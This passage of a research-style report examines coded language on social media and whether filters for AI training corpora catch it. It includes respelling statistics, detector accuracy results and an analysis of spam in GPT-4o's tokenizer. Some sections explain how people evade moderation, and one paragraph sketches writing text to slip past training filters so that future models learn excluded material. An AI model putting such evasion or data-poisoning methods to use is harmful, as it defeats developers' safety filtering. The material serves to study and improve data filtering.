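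The random nouns are the most useful check. Across all the models and measures, 32 of 56 comparisons were significant for sensitive subjects, against 18 of 56 for the nouns. The gap supports the idea that censorship plays a part, but 18 is high for words that nobody censors, so some of the difference between scripts must come from other things, such as regional culture or the amount of text available in each. The study also used more than twice as many sensitive subjects as nouns, which makes small differences easier to detect among the subjects. The researchers acknowledge that they can't be sure of the cause without knowing what the models were trained on.

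Ahmed and colleagues build on an earlier study by Yang and Roberts, which had more control over the training text. Yang and Roberts trained one set of word embeddings on Baidu Baike and another on the Chinese Wikipedia, then compared them. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning based on the words that appear near it. The two sets associated very different adjectives with subjects that the Communist Party censors. The training text certainly caused this difference, but censorship may not be the only reason the texts differ, because the two encyclopedias also have different writers and editorial rules.

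If censorship is the cause, incomplete removal can change a model's usual answers about a subject without removing the information it learned. ChatGPT evidently had information about the camps, since its answers in Traditional characters included it. The censored text in its corpus seems to have influenced its default account in Simplified characters. A person who knew what to ask might well have obtained the other account in either script, but the study did not test this.

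A filter that covers only one language or one group of websites may produce a model that seems to lack hazardous knowledge when prompted in that language but has still learned it from other text. A developer who tests the model only in the filtered language could then greatly overestimate what the filter removed.

The result is more encouraging for using training data to shape attitudes, which O'Brien and colleagues expected to be difficult. But state media and censored encyclopedias also add a lot of approved writing on the same subjects, and Ahmed and colleagues' definition of censored text includes altered text as well as what remains after deletion. The lean towards permitted views may come as much from this added material as from what censors removed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, too, adding stories about well-behaved AI systems changed a model's choices more than filtering did.

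None of this evidence isolates the effect of coded text. The Simplified Chinese web contains many puns about Xi and 4 June, yet the models' answers still leaned towards the official view. The puns may have been too rare to matter, or the models may not have understood them. A cleaner test would be to train a model only on text from mainland platforms and then ask it, in plain words, what happened on 4 June 1989.

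## How coded words on social media arise and how fast they change

Using the wrong word on Instagram or TikTok is more likely to get a post removed than to involve the police. But a removed post can cost people who make videos for a living some of their income, so many of them disguise their words as a precaution. Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues (2024), in *Among the New Words*, a survey of new vocabulary in the journal *American Speech*, point out that creators have no public list of forbidden words. They have to guess, so they avoid words on related subjects as well as the obvious ones.

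A code often starts when a user suspects that a word has reduced their audience, tries a substitute, and keeps it if the next post does better. Other users copy it. Once it is popular, journalists explain it and moderators can add it to their lists. Users may then switch to a new code or keep using the old one. "Unalive" began as a way around moderation, and Hughes and colleagues report that it now circulates more widely as slang.

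A writer can't disguise a word too thoroughly, because the intended readers still have to understand it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* treats this limit as a threshold of comprehensibility that depends on how much context the writer and readers share. On many platforms people also need to be able to search for the coded word, so a community can't use a different one in every post.

### Instagram's banned tags

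In 2012, Instagram banned several hashtags that promoted eating disorders. Members of these communities had used the hashtags to find each other's posts, so they needed new ones. *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor and colleagues, 2016) describes what happened next, and *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis using the same posts.

The researchers could not search for the banned tags, so they started with nine related tags that were still searchable. They collected posts for 30 days and picked the most popular tags that promoted eating disorders. After they removed ambiguous tags and tags about recovery, 72 remained. They used these to find 6.5 million posts from January 2011 to November 2014.

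Among the most popular tags in those posts, the team found 17 that Instagram had banned or placed behind a warning and that people had respelled. It wrote search patterns to find the respellings and checked the matches by hand, which produced 672 respellings, an average of about 40 per original tag.

About 2.4 million posts contained one of the 17 tags or a respelling of one, and 51 per cent contained only respellings. A filter that matched only the 17 original tags would therefore have missed about half of these posts.

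Stewart and colleagues measured how far each respelling was from the original by edit distance, the fewest single-letter insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. For example, "anoreksya" is three edits from "anorexia", because the writer replaced "x" with "k", added an "s" and replaced "i" with "y". Respellings became more common over time, and the use of those that were three or four edits from the original grew especially quickly.

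The researchers used Twitter for comparison because it had not restricted these tags. On Instagram, 51.9 per cent of the posts contained a respelling, compared with 15.0 per cent of 4,043 tweets. The share on Instagram was 13.1 percentage points higher after the ban, while the share on Twitter did not change significantly. Of the 608 tweets with a respelling, only 23 had one that differed from the original by more than a single edit. The two sites have different users and the Twitter sample is small, but the contrast is good evidence that the ban caused much of the respelling.

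However, the counts overstate how much people were deliberately evading the ban. The most common tags one edit away from an original include "eatingdisorders", a plural, and "bulimic", an adjective. The ban applied only to exact strings, so tags like these escaped it whether or not the writer intended that. At three and four edits, the most common tags are versions of one group's name with digits and underscores added, so that group's popularity may explain some of the apparent trend towards stranger spellings.

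New members drove the change. People in their first ten weeks of posting used more respellings, and more extreme ones, than those who had posted for longer. As members stayed, they moved back towards standard spelling. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have wanted to prove they belonged or to claim a tag as their own. Some apparent newcomers may have been people who had returned with another account after Instagram banned them.

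Chancellor and colleagues found that posts with respelled tags attracted more likes and comments. When Stewart and colleagues controlled for members' popularity, using a respelling no longer made a significant difference. Each additional edit to the spelling was still associated with roughly 1 per cent more likes, but not with more comments. The ban evidently did not deprive these posts of their audience, but there is little evidence that the respelling made them popular.

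People discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often in the respelled posts than in posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016). If the same is true in a training corpus, a filter that misses respellings will leave in some of the most harmful writing on the subject.

Catching the respellings themselves would not be very hard. Software that accepts near matches could find about 70 per cent of them without a list, since 474 of the 672 were within two edits of an original tag. This works best for long words, because short ones can match ordinary words by mistake. The original tag "ana", short for anorexia, is a single edit from both "and" and "any".

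### TikTok and the rules that users imagine

TikTok users disguise many words unrelated to hazards. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) gives "lesbian" and "dead" as examples of words that people worry about using. In a poll Forbes reported in 2022, nearly a third of American social media users said they had used emojis or alternative phrases to get around moderation.

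For *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) interviewed 19 creators in the summer of 2022 and found that the creators used codes to post about harmless subjects they believed the platform did not want. Many made videos about sex education, gay and transgender life or race, and had lost videos without understanding why. One had a video taken down after writing the word "harassment" in a discussion of sexual assault, and later kept similar videos up by disguising the word.

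The creators learned by trial and error. Some began by swapping letters for symbols, then moved to new words, emojis or gestures because they thought TikTok had started to detect the respellings. Several said that a new word such as "unalive" worked better than "suicide" with altered punctuation. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Klug says that if people replace the letters in "boobs" with digits, "it won't take long for TikTok to catch on".

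These are the creators' impressions, and they can't see the system they are trying to evade. The researchers' searches suggest that TikTok was slower to respond than the creators believed. In June 2022, the researchers compiled 70 codes from news articles and social media and searched TikTok for each one. Only three searches returned a warning or a helpline message instead of videos. TikTok may have quietly shown videos with the other 67 codes to fewer people, but it had not blocked searches for them, even though journalists had already explained many of them.

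Some users disguise words that no filter blocks. One of the 19 creators discussed abortion rights openly and was surprised that others thought they needed a code. Hughes and colleagues describe people who put asterisks in harmless words, or who disguise words on sites that do not monitor text, such as Tumblr. Chinese video creators also did this. In Zhao's study, commercial checking tools flagged only about a third of the words that creators had disguised in their captions.

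*Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025), a study of far-right audio trends on TikTok, tracked which videos and accounts disappeared and found very few removals, even when the audio or text was explicitly hateful. The study suggests that TikTok relies heavily on users to report such videos, and people who enjoy them are unlikely to report them.

On TikTok, a coded word is a poor sign that a post is hazardous. A developer that removed every post with algospeak would lose a lot of sex education and very little far-right material. Captions may preserve emoji but not gestures, such as a bent wrist that means "gay", so as creators move from text to gestures and whispered words, less of what they hide gets into a text corpus.

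### Vaccine groups that became dance parties

Some Facebook groups opposed to Covid vaccines adopted a set of code words all at once. In July 2021, NBC News reported that they had renamed themselves "Dance Party" or "Dinner Party" to avoid bans, and that one such group had more than 40,000 followers (quoted in Gruber, 2021). According to The Week's *How anti-vaccine groups are camouflaging themselves on Facebook*, members wrote that they had "danced" or "drunk beer" to mean they had been vaccinated, and used "pizza" for Pfizer and "Moana" for Moderna.

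Nobody could have worked out these codes from their spelling, so the groups gave members a legend, and some members passed screenshots to NBC. A code for tens of thousands of people is hard to keep secret because newcomers have to be taught it. The groups were mostly private and did not appear in Facebook's search, so a web crawler would probably have missed both the posts and the legend. It could have found the news reports.

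It is unclear whether the code words protected the groups from removal. Media Matters, an American organisation that monitors conservative media, found that members of one group had set up a backup on 18 July in case Facebook removed the original. The backup already had over 11,000 members, and a moderator was reminding them to use code words. Media Matters later counted 79 active groups about supposed vaccine deaths and injuries, with nearly 340,000 members in total. But it blamed Facebook for failing to act against such groups, and if Facebook was making little effort to find them, they might have survived without code words.

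The evidence from individual posts is also mixed. *People are using coded language to avoid social media moderation* (Steinberg, 2021), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes an Instagram user who wrote "vachscenes" to see whether the platform would still attach its standard link to Covid information. Eight days later, the post had no link. Yet Facebook labeled a false claim that misspelled a vaccine's brand name.

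In late October 2021, more than a year and a half into the pandemic, Steinberg also asked Twitter about "c0vid", spelled with a zero. Twitter replied that it was working to add the spelling to its detection systems. A platform can evidently go a long time without detecting a disguise as simple and old as replacing a letter with a digit.

*Folk Theories of Avoiding Content Moderation* (Moran, Grasso and Koltai, 2022) describes the tactics of Instagram users who opposed vaccines, such as changing the spelling of key words. Moran told Steinberg that elaborate codes can strengthen a group's sense of community but may also limit how far its claims spread, because outsiders no longer understand them. Coded references to Tiananmen Square similarly mean little to people who don't already know about it.

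### Dog whistles and their glossaries

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of more than 300 dog whistles, with explanations and examples. Kruk and colleagues used it to look for dog whistles in congressional speeches and on Reddit. They needed a language model to separate the coded uses from the innocent ones, and collected 16,550 examples.

A person could maintain the glossary's three hundred entries, which are fewer than the respellings people found for 17 Instagram tags. Because dog whistles also have harmless meanings, the glossary would be more useful for choosing passages that a classifier should examine closely than as a blocklist.

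A glossary of coded terms lists only those that somebody has noticed. Several teams have written software to find new ones, usually by looking for words that appear in the same contexts as known terms. In a review of this work, Firoozfar and colleagues point out that most methods need a known term or subject to start from, and search only within a chosen collection of text. Zhu and colleagues' method, for example, starts from drug names. Such software can probably find a new word for a familiar drug, but is less likely to find a code for something nobody thought to look for.

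Publicity can end a code quickly. After the US Supreme Court removed the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, people on social media began offering to take others "camping", meaning to help them travel to another state for an abortion. The code was soon so well known that an academic told NBC News, "A code isn't a code if you tell everybody what the code is". In the years after 1988, critics similarly publicized the racial message they accused politicians of sending with the name "Willie Horton".

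Some codes stay in use after they become widely known because their users want deniability more than secrecy. A politician who says "property rights" can insist on the plain meaning, even if every journalist knows the coded one. Everyone involved knows what the watermelon means as a Palestinian symbol, but it has lasted for decades because it helps people avoid searches for particular words and has become a symbol in its own right. Hughes and colleagues trace it to 1967, when Israel banned the display of the Palestinian flag. Israel lifted the ban in 1993, but the watermelon emoji, available since 2015, was still common in posts during the war in Gaza.

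### How fast codes change

Few researchers have measured the speed of these changes directly. The table collects the available figures, including two from Chinese platforms.

| Measure | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| New respellings of restricted tags | About 14 to 21 a month | Average for 17 Instagram tags, 2011 to 2014, calculated from the total of 672 |
| Growth in the use of respellings | 13.1 percentage points | Share of Instagram posts with a respelling, before and after the 2012 ban |
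| Known codes that the platform's search blocked | 3 of 70 | TikTok in June 2022 |
| Updates to a censor's word list | 21 between February and May 2015 | The stricter list of the Chinese video app YY |
| Time until censors removed a disguised post | 3.94 hours on average | Weibo posts with homophones that censors removed individually |
| Age of a code still in use | At least 56 years | The watermelon as a Palestinian symbol, 1967 to 2023 |

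The first figure is a range because the total does not show when each respelling appeared. There were about 21 a month if all 672 appeared after the ban, or about 14 if people invented them evenly over the whole period of the data. Either way, each tag gained roughly one new spelling a month on average. The rate could also have been high just after the ban and much lower later.

None of these figures gives the typical lifetime of a code, from its first use until people abandon it, and no study that measures this has been found. The table also lacks a good estimate of how long Western platforms take to respond to a new code. The only evidence is anecdotal, such as Twitter's delay in responding to "c0vid" and the TikTok creators' feeling that the system had learned "seggs".

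The same is true of drug slang. Hughes and colleagues describe an arms race in which legal cannabis companies adopt dealers' words in their advertising, so dealers need new ones. This is a plausible reason for rapid change, but they don't say how long a word lasts. They also note that many drug emojis are pictures of much older slang, such as a stone for "stoned". Even if the emoji has been used this way for only a few years, a filter that includes the older slang already has the word it depicts, though not the emoji itself.

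Respellings seem to change faster than coded meanings of ordinary words, probably because a respelling is easy to ban and a user can invent another in seconds. A coded meaning is harder to ban and takes a community longer to learn, so people have more reason to keep it.

This partly helps a developer, because the codes that change fastest are often the easiest to match with a general pattern, and those that a pattern can't match may last long enough for someone to write them down. The worst case is a code that uses ordinary words and also changes quickly, like the vocabulary of the dance party groups. These groups can replace their whole theme in an afternoon by posting a new legend.

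Techniques for making codes also appear to change more slowly than the codes themselves. Firoozfar and colleagues developed their classes of technique partly from earlier research and partly from samples of posts, and they needed no new class when they checked a final set of 300 held-out posts. Hughes and colleagues observe that most of these tricks with sound, spelling and meaning are older than the internet. A classifier trained on techniques might therefore handle codes that weren't in its training data, but a check on posts from the same period can't show whether the classes will still be sufficient in ten years.

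### Old text and later explanations

A developer filters a post months or years after a moderator had to judge it. By then, a journalist may have explained the coded word, a linguist may have recorded it, and later posts may have made its meaning clear.

The Instagram study is a small example of how hindsight makes coded words easier to find. In late 2014, long before modern language models, the researchers used search patterns and some manual checking to recover hundreds of respellings from posts, some of them almost four years old. Blocking each respelling as it appeared would have been much harder for a platform.

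The writers also have no reason to adapt to a training filter. When TikTok removes a video, its creator notices and changes the wording of the next one. The arms race between users and platforms depends on this feedback. If an AI developer drops a video's caption from a training corpus, the video stays up and the creator never finds out. The developer can therefore improve its filter without causing anyone to write differently, and can apply the improved filter to everything people wrote before. This is an inference from how the two systems work, and nobody appears to have measured how much a filter's recall on coded text improves with hindsight.

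A glossary of coded words covers recent text least well, because outsiders need time to explain new codes. Suppose, for illustration, that this takes a year and that a corpus contains equal amounts of text from each of the past ten years. The glossary would then miss codes that were new in the latest year's text, which is a tenth of the corpus. If the amount of text doubled every two years instead, the latest year would make up about 30 per cent. Most developers want recent text so that their models know about recent events, which makes the problem worse. A developer could leave out the latest year of posts from forums where coded language is common and use them to train a later model, but the current model would then know less about how people talk now.

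Each new crawl of the web brings new codes, so developers have to keep updating their filtering glossaries. A developer can refilter an old crawl with a better glossary, but this only helps models it has not yet trained. A model whose weights are already public keeps whatever it learned from codes the developer missed.

A glossary can also become misleading as it ages. "Danced" meant "vaccinated" in certain Facebook groups in 2021 and almost nowhere else. A filter could use that entry safely only with a record of where and when the text was written, which web crawls do not always preserve. "Unalive" was once a fairly good sign that a post concerned death or suicide and that its writer feared moderation, but it is becoming a weaker sign of both as it spreads into jokes and everyday speech.

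Outsiders never notice some codes. Journalists explained the vaccine groups' vocabulary because the groups were large and the subject was in the news. A few dozen people who exchange fraud techniques on an obscure forum may never attract a journalist or a linguist, so their code could still be unexplained ten years later. Hindsight is therefore most useful for popular codes, which account for most coded text but not necessarily the most dangerous.

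Finally, someone could write text to get past a training filter. This would be difficult if the filter were secret, since the writer would get no feedback. But if a developer publishes its blocklist, anyone can avoid the words on it, and if it publishes its classifier, anyone can test a document before posting it, as Chinese video creators already do with commercial checking tools. Few drug dealers or anti-vaccine campaigners would bother, because they gain nothing from being in a training corpus. The risk comes from people who want future models to learn something that developers are trying to keep out. They would have to get enough text onto the web, in a form that developers collect, to affect what a model learns.

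This gives developers a reason for some of the secrecy that O'Brien and colleagues complained about, but not all of it. A developer could publish how much text its filter removed, how well the filter did on coded examples and how recently it updated its glossary, without releasing the list of words.

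## Whether filters recognise coded text

Learning what a code meant after people have used it helps a developer only if software can apply that knowledge to hundreds of millions of pages. Researchers have built many detectors for coded language and tested them mainly on posts from social media and underground forums. The filters that developers have documented for training corpora are usually much simpler than these detectors.

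### Finding code words from context

Before 2021, most software for finding euphemisms gave each word a single embedding that covered all its uses. This worked for slang with only one meaning but failed for words like "ice", which can mean methamphetamine, because sentences about frozen water vastly outnumber those about the drug.

Zhu and colleagues looked at individual sentences instead. Their method needs a large collection of posts and a list of plain terms, such as the formal names of drugs:

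1. The software finds sentences that contain a listed term and masks the term, leaving a blank.
2. It discards sentences whose other words give little clue to what is missing.
3. A masked language model, which has learned to fill in blanks, proposes words for the remaining gaps.
4. The software ranks the proposed words, and the top ones become candidate euphemisms.

On the best datasets, eight or nine of the top 20 candidates were known euphemisms. The method was 30 to 400 per cent better than earlier ones, depending on the dataset. Some of the other candidates were real euphemisms missing from the researchers' lists, so the true accuracy was a little higher. A second algorithm predicts which drug or weapon a euphemism stands for.

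A blocklist in which more than half the words were wrong would remove a lot of harmless text, but a person can check 20 candidates in a few minutes. The method also combines clues from many sentences, as a language model does in training. A developer that ran such a tool over its own corpus before filtering could therefore reduce the model's advantage over a page-by-page filter. This is an inference from results on forum posts, where talk about drugs is much more common than on the web as a whole.

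Software can also look a word up. Zhu and colleagues describe a system for the Chinese search engine Baidu that judged search terms by the pages they returned. They note that it would struggle with short, innocent-looking euphemisms such as "blueberries", because most of the results would be about fruit.

### Large models on coded posts

More recent detectors ask a large language model whether a post contains coded language. Firoozfar and colleagues tested three such models in 2026 on 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts. Two people had labelled every post, and 44.8 per cent contained coded language. That share is high because the team looked for posts likely to contain it.

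Each model judged the posts with and without a guide to the team's 11 classes of technique. For comparison, the team trained two simple classifiers, one on word counts and the other on short letter sequences.

| Detector | Accuracy without the guide (%) | Accuracy with the guide (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 84.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8 | 82.8 |
| Classifier using words | 68.1 | not applicable |
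| Classifier using letters | 68.4 | not applicable |

A detector that called every post uncoded would score 55.2 per cent.

Accuracy counts both missed coded posts and wrongly flagged uncoded posts, but the rate of each error can be calculated from the published averages. GPT-5.4 found about 60 per cent of the coded posts without the guide and about 77 per cent with it. With the guide, the share of uncoded posts that it wrongly flagged also rose, from about 7 to about 10 per cent.

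That false alarm rate would matter more in a real corpus. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 forum posts are in code. With the guide, GPT-5.4 would find 77 of them and wrongly flag about 990 others, so only about 7 per cent of the flagged posts would be in code. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend the method only as a first screening step, with a separate judgement about harm.

Detection rates varied widely with the type of code. With the guide, GPT-5.4 found 94 per cent of posts with altered spelling, but only 71 per cent of posts that gave an existing word or symbol a new meaning, the lowest figure for any class. This fits the expectation that codes made from ordinary words are the hardest to filter.

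An incomplete guide can be worse than none. When the team gave GPT-5.4 either of two older lists of techniques, its accuracy fell slightly below the 78.5 per cent it had reached without one. Instructions for a filter model could have the same effect if they describe only the codes the developer already knows.

The two simple classifiers are weak evidence of what a small filter can do. The team tested them on codes that were not in their training examples, which imitates new slang fairly well, but the classifiers had fewer than 2,000 posts to learn from and no prior knowledge of language. A small pretrained model like the one O'Brien and colleagues used would probably do better, though the study did not test one.

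### Coded Chinese and dog whistles

The large models did much worse in Chinese. Firoozfar and colleagues tested them on 800 of the Google Maps reviews that Wan and colleagues had collected, about half of them in code, and did not adapt the guide to Chinese. GPT-5.4 marked 12 per cent of the coded expressions without the guide and 36 per cent with it. The guide raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's figure from 36 to 62 per cent and DeepSeek V4's from 9 to 24 per cent.

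DeepSeek's result is surprising for a model from a Chinese company. The instructions may explain it, since the team wrote them for English posts. The reviews also contain puns that individual diners invented, and a code that thousands of people share might be easier to recognise. Because the reviews are complaints about food and service, the test measures how well models notice disguised Chinese, but not how well they notice hazards. Still, a developer who tested a filter only on coded English would probably greatly overestimate how well it works on coded Chinese.

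Detecting dog whistles requires a different skill, because the sentence usually makes sense when read literally. A filter also has to detect the expression without being told to look for it. Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 directly about listed dog whistles, and Kruk and colleagues searched for listed ones before a language model judged them, so neither study measured the recall of a filter applied to ordinary pages without a list.

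### When a disguise hides too much

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* uses its 700 disguised sentences about Covid to measure how soon a disguise that defeats detectors also defeats readers.

The researchers asked GPT-4o which six words in each original sentence had most influenced its judgement that the sentence was misinformation. They then disguised up to five of those words, one after another, using seven techniques. Seven language models had to decide whether each resulting sentence was misinformation and restore the original words.

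To describe the results, the researchers fitted a curve for each technique:

share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *x*₀)))

Here *x* is the amount of disguise, measured in words, and *k* controls how steep the curve is. The share reaches one half at *x*₀. The curve rises (*k* > 0) for the share of sentences that escape detection and falls (*k* < 0) for the share that a model can decode. On the falling curve, *x*₀ is the threshold of comprehensibility.

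The number of sentences that escaped detection rose significantly with the amount of disguise in 45 of the 49 combinations of model and technique. With six of the seven techniques, half of the sentences escaped GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, once 2.7 to 5.2 words were altered, depending on the technique. With the seventh, the model still flagged more than 80 per cent of sentences after five changes.

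The technique that let sentences escape detection soonest was also one of the hardest to decode. After a single substitution, GPT-4o-mini could restore the original word in only about 40 per cent of cases. With at least one other technique, however, the model could still decode most of the altered words when half of the sentences escaped, so it evidently did not use everything it could decode when judging them. A filter might catch more if it first decoded each sentence and then judged the decoded version.

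If the trade-off also holds in pretraining, it limits what a model can learn from heavily disguised text. The concern is then text that is disguised enough to pass a small filter but that a large model can still decode in training. This is an inference, and a model may decode in training what it could not decode in an isolated sentence.

The experiment is also rather artificial. It used language models in place of human readers, and it had GPT-4o choose the words whose disguise was most likely to affect detection, whereas ordinary users have to guess which words to change.

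### The cost of a better reader

The best classifier in Chen and colleagues' tests cost too much to run over their whole corpus, and a rule of thumb shows why. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, and about six when it trains on the token. If a filter with *n* parameters reads the whole corpus of a model with *N* parameters, then:

cost of filtering ÷ cost of training ≈ 2*n* ÷ 6*N* = *n* ÷ 3*N*

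A filter of 100 million parameters adds about 0.3 per cent to the compute needed to train a model of 10 billion parameters. A filter as large as the model adds a third, and a filter of 100 billion parameters uses more than three times as much compute as the training.

A developer of a much larger model can use a larger filter for the same percentage of training compute, but the filter will still be a small fraction of the model's size. If the ability to decode text depends on size, the model will always understand some text that the filter can't. The main way around this is to reuse one filtered corpus for many models, so that the compute for a larger filter is spread across them.

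Developers can also save money by using the large model selectively. It could read only the pages a small classifier is unsure about, but would then miss any coded page that the small classifier confidently passed. It could instead read everything from a few forums where coded language is common, or label a sample of pages to train the small classifier. In Anthropic's tests on plain text about weapons, a small classifier trained on labelled examples performed nearly as well as the large model. No comparable test on coded text has been found.

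### Filters in use

The filters that Stranisci and colleagues audited are much weaker than the large models in these tests. Two are word lists, one of slurs from the Hatebase database and the other of sexual vocabulary, which was used for C4. The other two are classifiers. One is the toxicity classifier from Dolma, an open training corpus, and the other is HateBERT, which was built on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse.

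The team ran all four on sentences from 102,727 English web pages. As a second check, it used three guardrails of about 8 billion parameters each. Guardrails are models that companies use to screen chatbot conversations.

Of the 257,210 sentences that passed all four filters, each guardrail marked between 3,921 and 10,800 (1.5 to 4.2 per cent) as unsafe. Many of these were about subjects the filters weren't meant to remove, so they could pass without being in code. For example, two-thirds of the sentences that Meta's Llama Guard marked were about intellectual property or privacy. Qwen3Guard most often classed the sentences it marked as non-violent crime or politics.

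The more serious failure involves toxicity and demeaning portrayals of groups, which three of the filters do target. All four filters passed 2,948 sentences that one guardrail, MD-Judge, flagged for such content. Nobody checked all of these flags, and many are probably wrong. In the team's sample of 500 sentences, weighted towards disputed cases, human annotators would have kept 91.3 per cent of those the guardrails flagged.

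Stranisci and colleagues also suspect that the guardrails rely heavily on particular words. They measured agreement between filters and guardrails with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The list of sexual words scored about 0.5 with two of the guardrails and 0.25 with the third, while the other three filters agreed only weakly with the guardrails. A simpler explanation for the list's higher agreement is that sexual text usually contains sexual words.

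Individual examples suggest that the guardrails can recognise coded text even when it has no explicit words. The filters missed the advertisement addressed to "a courteous, respectful man", which contains no sexual word, but two of the guardrails classified it as unsafe and the third as controversial. One sentence is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with Firoozfar and colleagues' finding that large models detect much of the coded language that simple classifiers miss.

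### What the filters remove by mistake

The sexual word list flagged sentences about some groups much more often than others. It flagged 99.3 per cent of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, 61.4 per cent of those that mentioned women and 47.3 per cent of those that mentioned men. The slur list flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often, apparently because it contains few of the slurs used against them.

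These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. The sexual word list flagged 99.3 per cent of such sentences about Central Americans. This does not mean it would remove that share of everything on the web about them.

Stranisci and colleagues regard the difference as erasure of marginalised people, but some of it could reflect what the pages contain. Two of the guardrails also flagged more than 95 per cent of the sentences about Central Americans, so many of these may come from pornography sites that advertise women by nationality. Removing them might be correct, but the training data would still contain less about Central Americans. The study does not report how many of these sentences human readers would have kept.

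The annotators' judgements are uncertain as well. Two linguistics students each weighed the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it. They agreed 85 per cent of the time, but both would keep nearly everything, so they would often agree by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. They justified keeping 76 sentences as practical information and 54 as political opinions.

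The labels for sex work were inconsistent. A sentence promoting "camgirls" was marked for removal because it treated women as merchandise, while an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad" was marked to keep because removing it would make sex workers less visible. All four filters let both through. Whether they missed one text or two depends on who writes the labels, and a classifier trained on such labels would learn the inconsistency.

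Stranisci and Hardmeier found a similar drawback when they benchmarked filtering strategies. The strategies reduced harmful text, but they also left groups that already face discrimination even less represented.

### Gambling phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary

The audit covers only filters that anyone can download. OpenAI does not publish its training corpora, but its models' vocabularies are public and contain some clues about the text used to build them. Days after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, researchers noticed that most of its longest Chinese tokens were phrases from pornography and gambling sites. The longest means "free Japanese porn video to watch". OpenAI did not respond to questions from *MIT Technology Review*, whose report appears in the AI Incident Database.

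A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens before a model reads it. Developers usually build one with byte-pair encoding, which starts with a sample of text and a vocabulary of single bytes. It repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in the sample and adds that pair to the vocabulary as one new token, until the vocabulary is full. A long phrase can therefore become a single token only if it occurs very often in the sample. Tokens are numbered in the order they are added, so a low number usually indicates a common phrase.

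Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had experts label every token in GPT-4o's vocabulary that is longer than two Chinese characters. The experts judged 773 of these tokens, or 46.6 per cent, to be polluted. Of the polluted tokens, 459 concerned gambling and 219 pornography. The rest came from unlicensed games and video sites or were just strange.

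| Vocabulary | Polluted long Chinese tokens | Share of all long Chinese tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 773 | 46.6 |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.68 |
| Qwen 2, 2.5 and 3 | 48 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are from the latest version of the paper. In its summary, the share for gambling and pornography alone is more than 40 per cent, but in the version Zhang and colleagues published at a conference, it is more than 23 per cent. Both versions contain the same table. The lower figure may come from a larger set of 3,920 labelled Chinese tokens, of which 912 (23.3 per cent) were polluted.

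The gap between GPT-4o and the Chinese models is probably even wider than the difference in the counts. A fine-tuned language model, rather than the experts, labelled the other vocabularies. The 17 tokens it found in DeepSeek's include everyday phrases such as "sex life" and "play game".

A tokenizer vocabulary without coded phrases does not prove that the training corpus had none. Alibaba built Qwen's vocabulary by adding common Chinese words to an older one from OpenAI. DeepSeek built its tokenizer from only 24 gigabytes of text, which would be fairly easy to clean. GPT-4's vocabulary had little room for such phrases. Meta's Llama 3 reuses about 100,000 tokens from an earlier OpenAI vocabulary, adds 28,000 more, and still has only about 100 long Chinese tokens.

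Most of the polluted phrases are not in code. "Everyday lottery" is a plain description, and many others are the names of betting sites. A Chinese speaker could have written a blocklist for them in an afternoon. Exceptions include "green grass", the name of a pornographic app. The labellers identified cases like this by searching for the phrase on Google, and the team's automatic detector does the same. If OpenAI's filters missed this text, it is more likely because the company paid little attention to Chinese spam than because the spammers disguised it well.

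### How much spam was there?

The share of tokens that come from spam does not measure the share of training text that does. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024) takes the news that more than 90 of the 100 longest Chinese tokens came from spam sites to mean that such phrases made up 90 per cent of the training language. Readers corrected this in the comments. One pointed out that spammers repeat the same long phrases, and byte-pair encoding builds tokens from strings that recur often.

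Zhang and colleagues tried to work out the real amount from the token numbers. In open corpora, they found that the frequency of token number *i* roughly follows:

frequency ≈ e^*a* × *i*^*b*

They fitted *a* and *b* to four open corpora and tested the method on a fifth, mC4. The method estimated that 3.13 per cent of the Chinese text was polluted, while the true figure was 2.14 per cent. For GPT-4o, they estimated that pages related to one Japanese pornographic actress made up about 0.5 per cent of the Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into an open corpus at that rate and built a tokenizer from it, the actress's name received token number 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o's vocabulary, 185,946.

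The paper also reports that her name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello". This seems to be a mistake, because the two have almost the same token number and so should have similar frequencies. The name has five characters and the greeting has two, so the factor probably compares amounts of text rather than numbers of appearances.

### Did the spam reach the model?

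All of these estimates describe the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer. Dominik Lukes, another commenter on Language Log, noted that the company may have trained the model on different text. The spam may have passed OpenAI's filters and entered pretraining, or OpenAI may have removed it before training the model.

The second reading would explain why GPT-4o handles these phrases poorly. Zhang and colleagues asked several models to explain tokens and to repeat them exactly. GPT-4o explained 88.0 per cent of normal Chinese tokens correctly but only 43.7 per cent of the polluted ones, and it repeated only 54.2 per cent of the polluted ones. The older GPT-4 Turbo explained 72.2 per cent of the same phrases and repeated all of them. Its vocabulary has no single tokens for them, so it processes each phrase as several shorter tokens that it has learned from other text. GPT-4o receives each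 phrase as one token, whose meaning it has to learn from scratch. It should have learned that meaning well if the token had appeared millions of times in pretraining.

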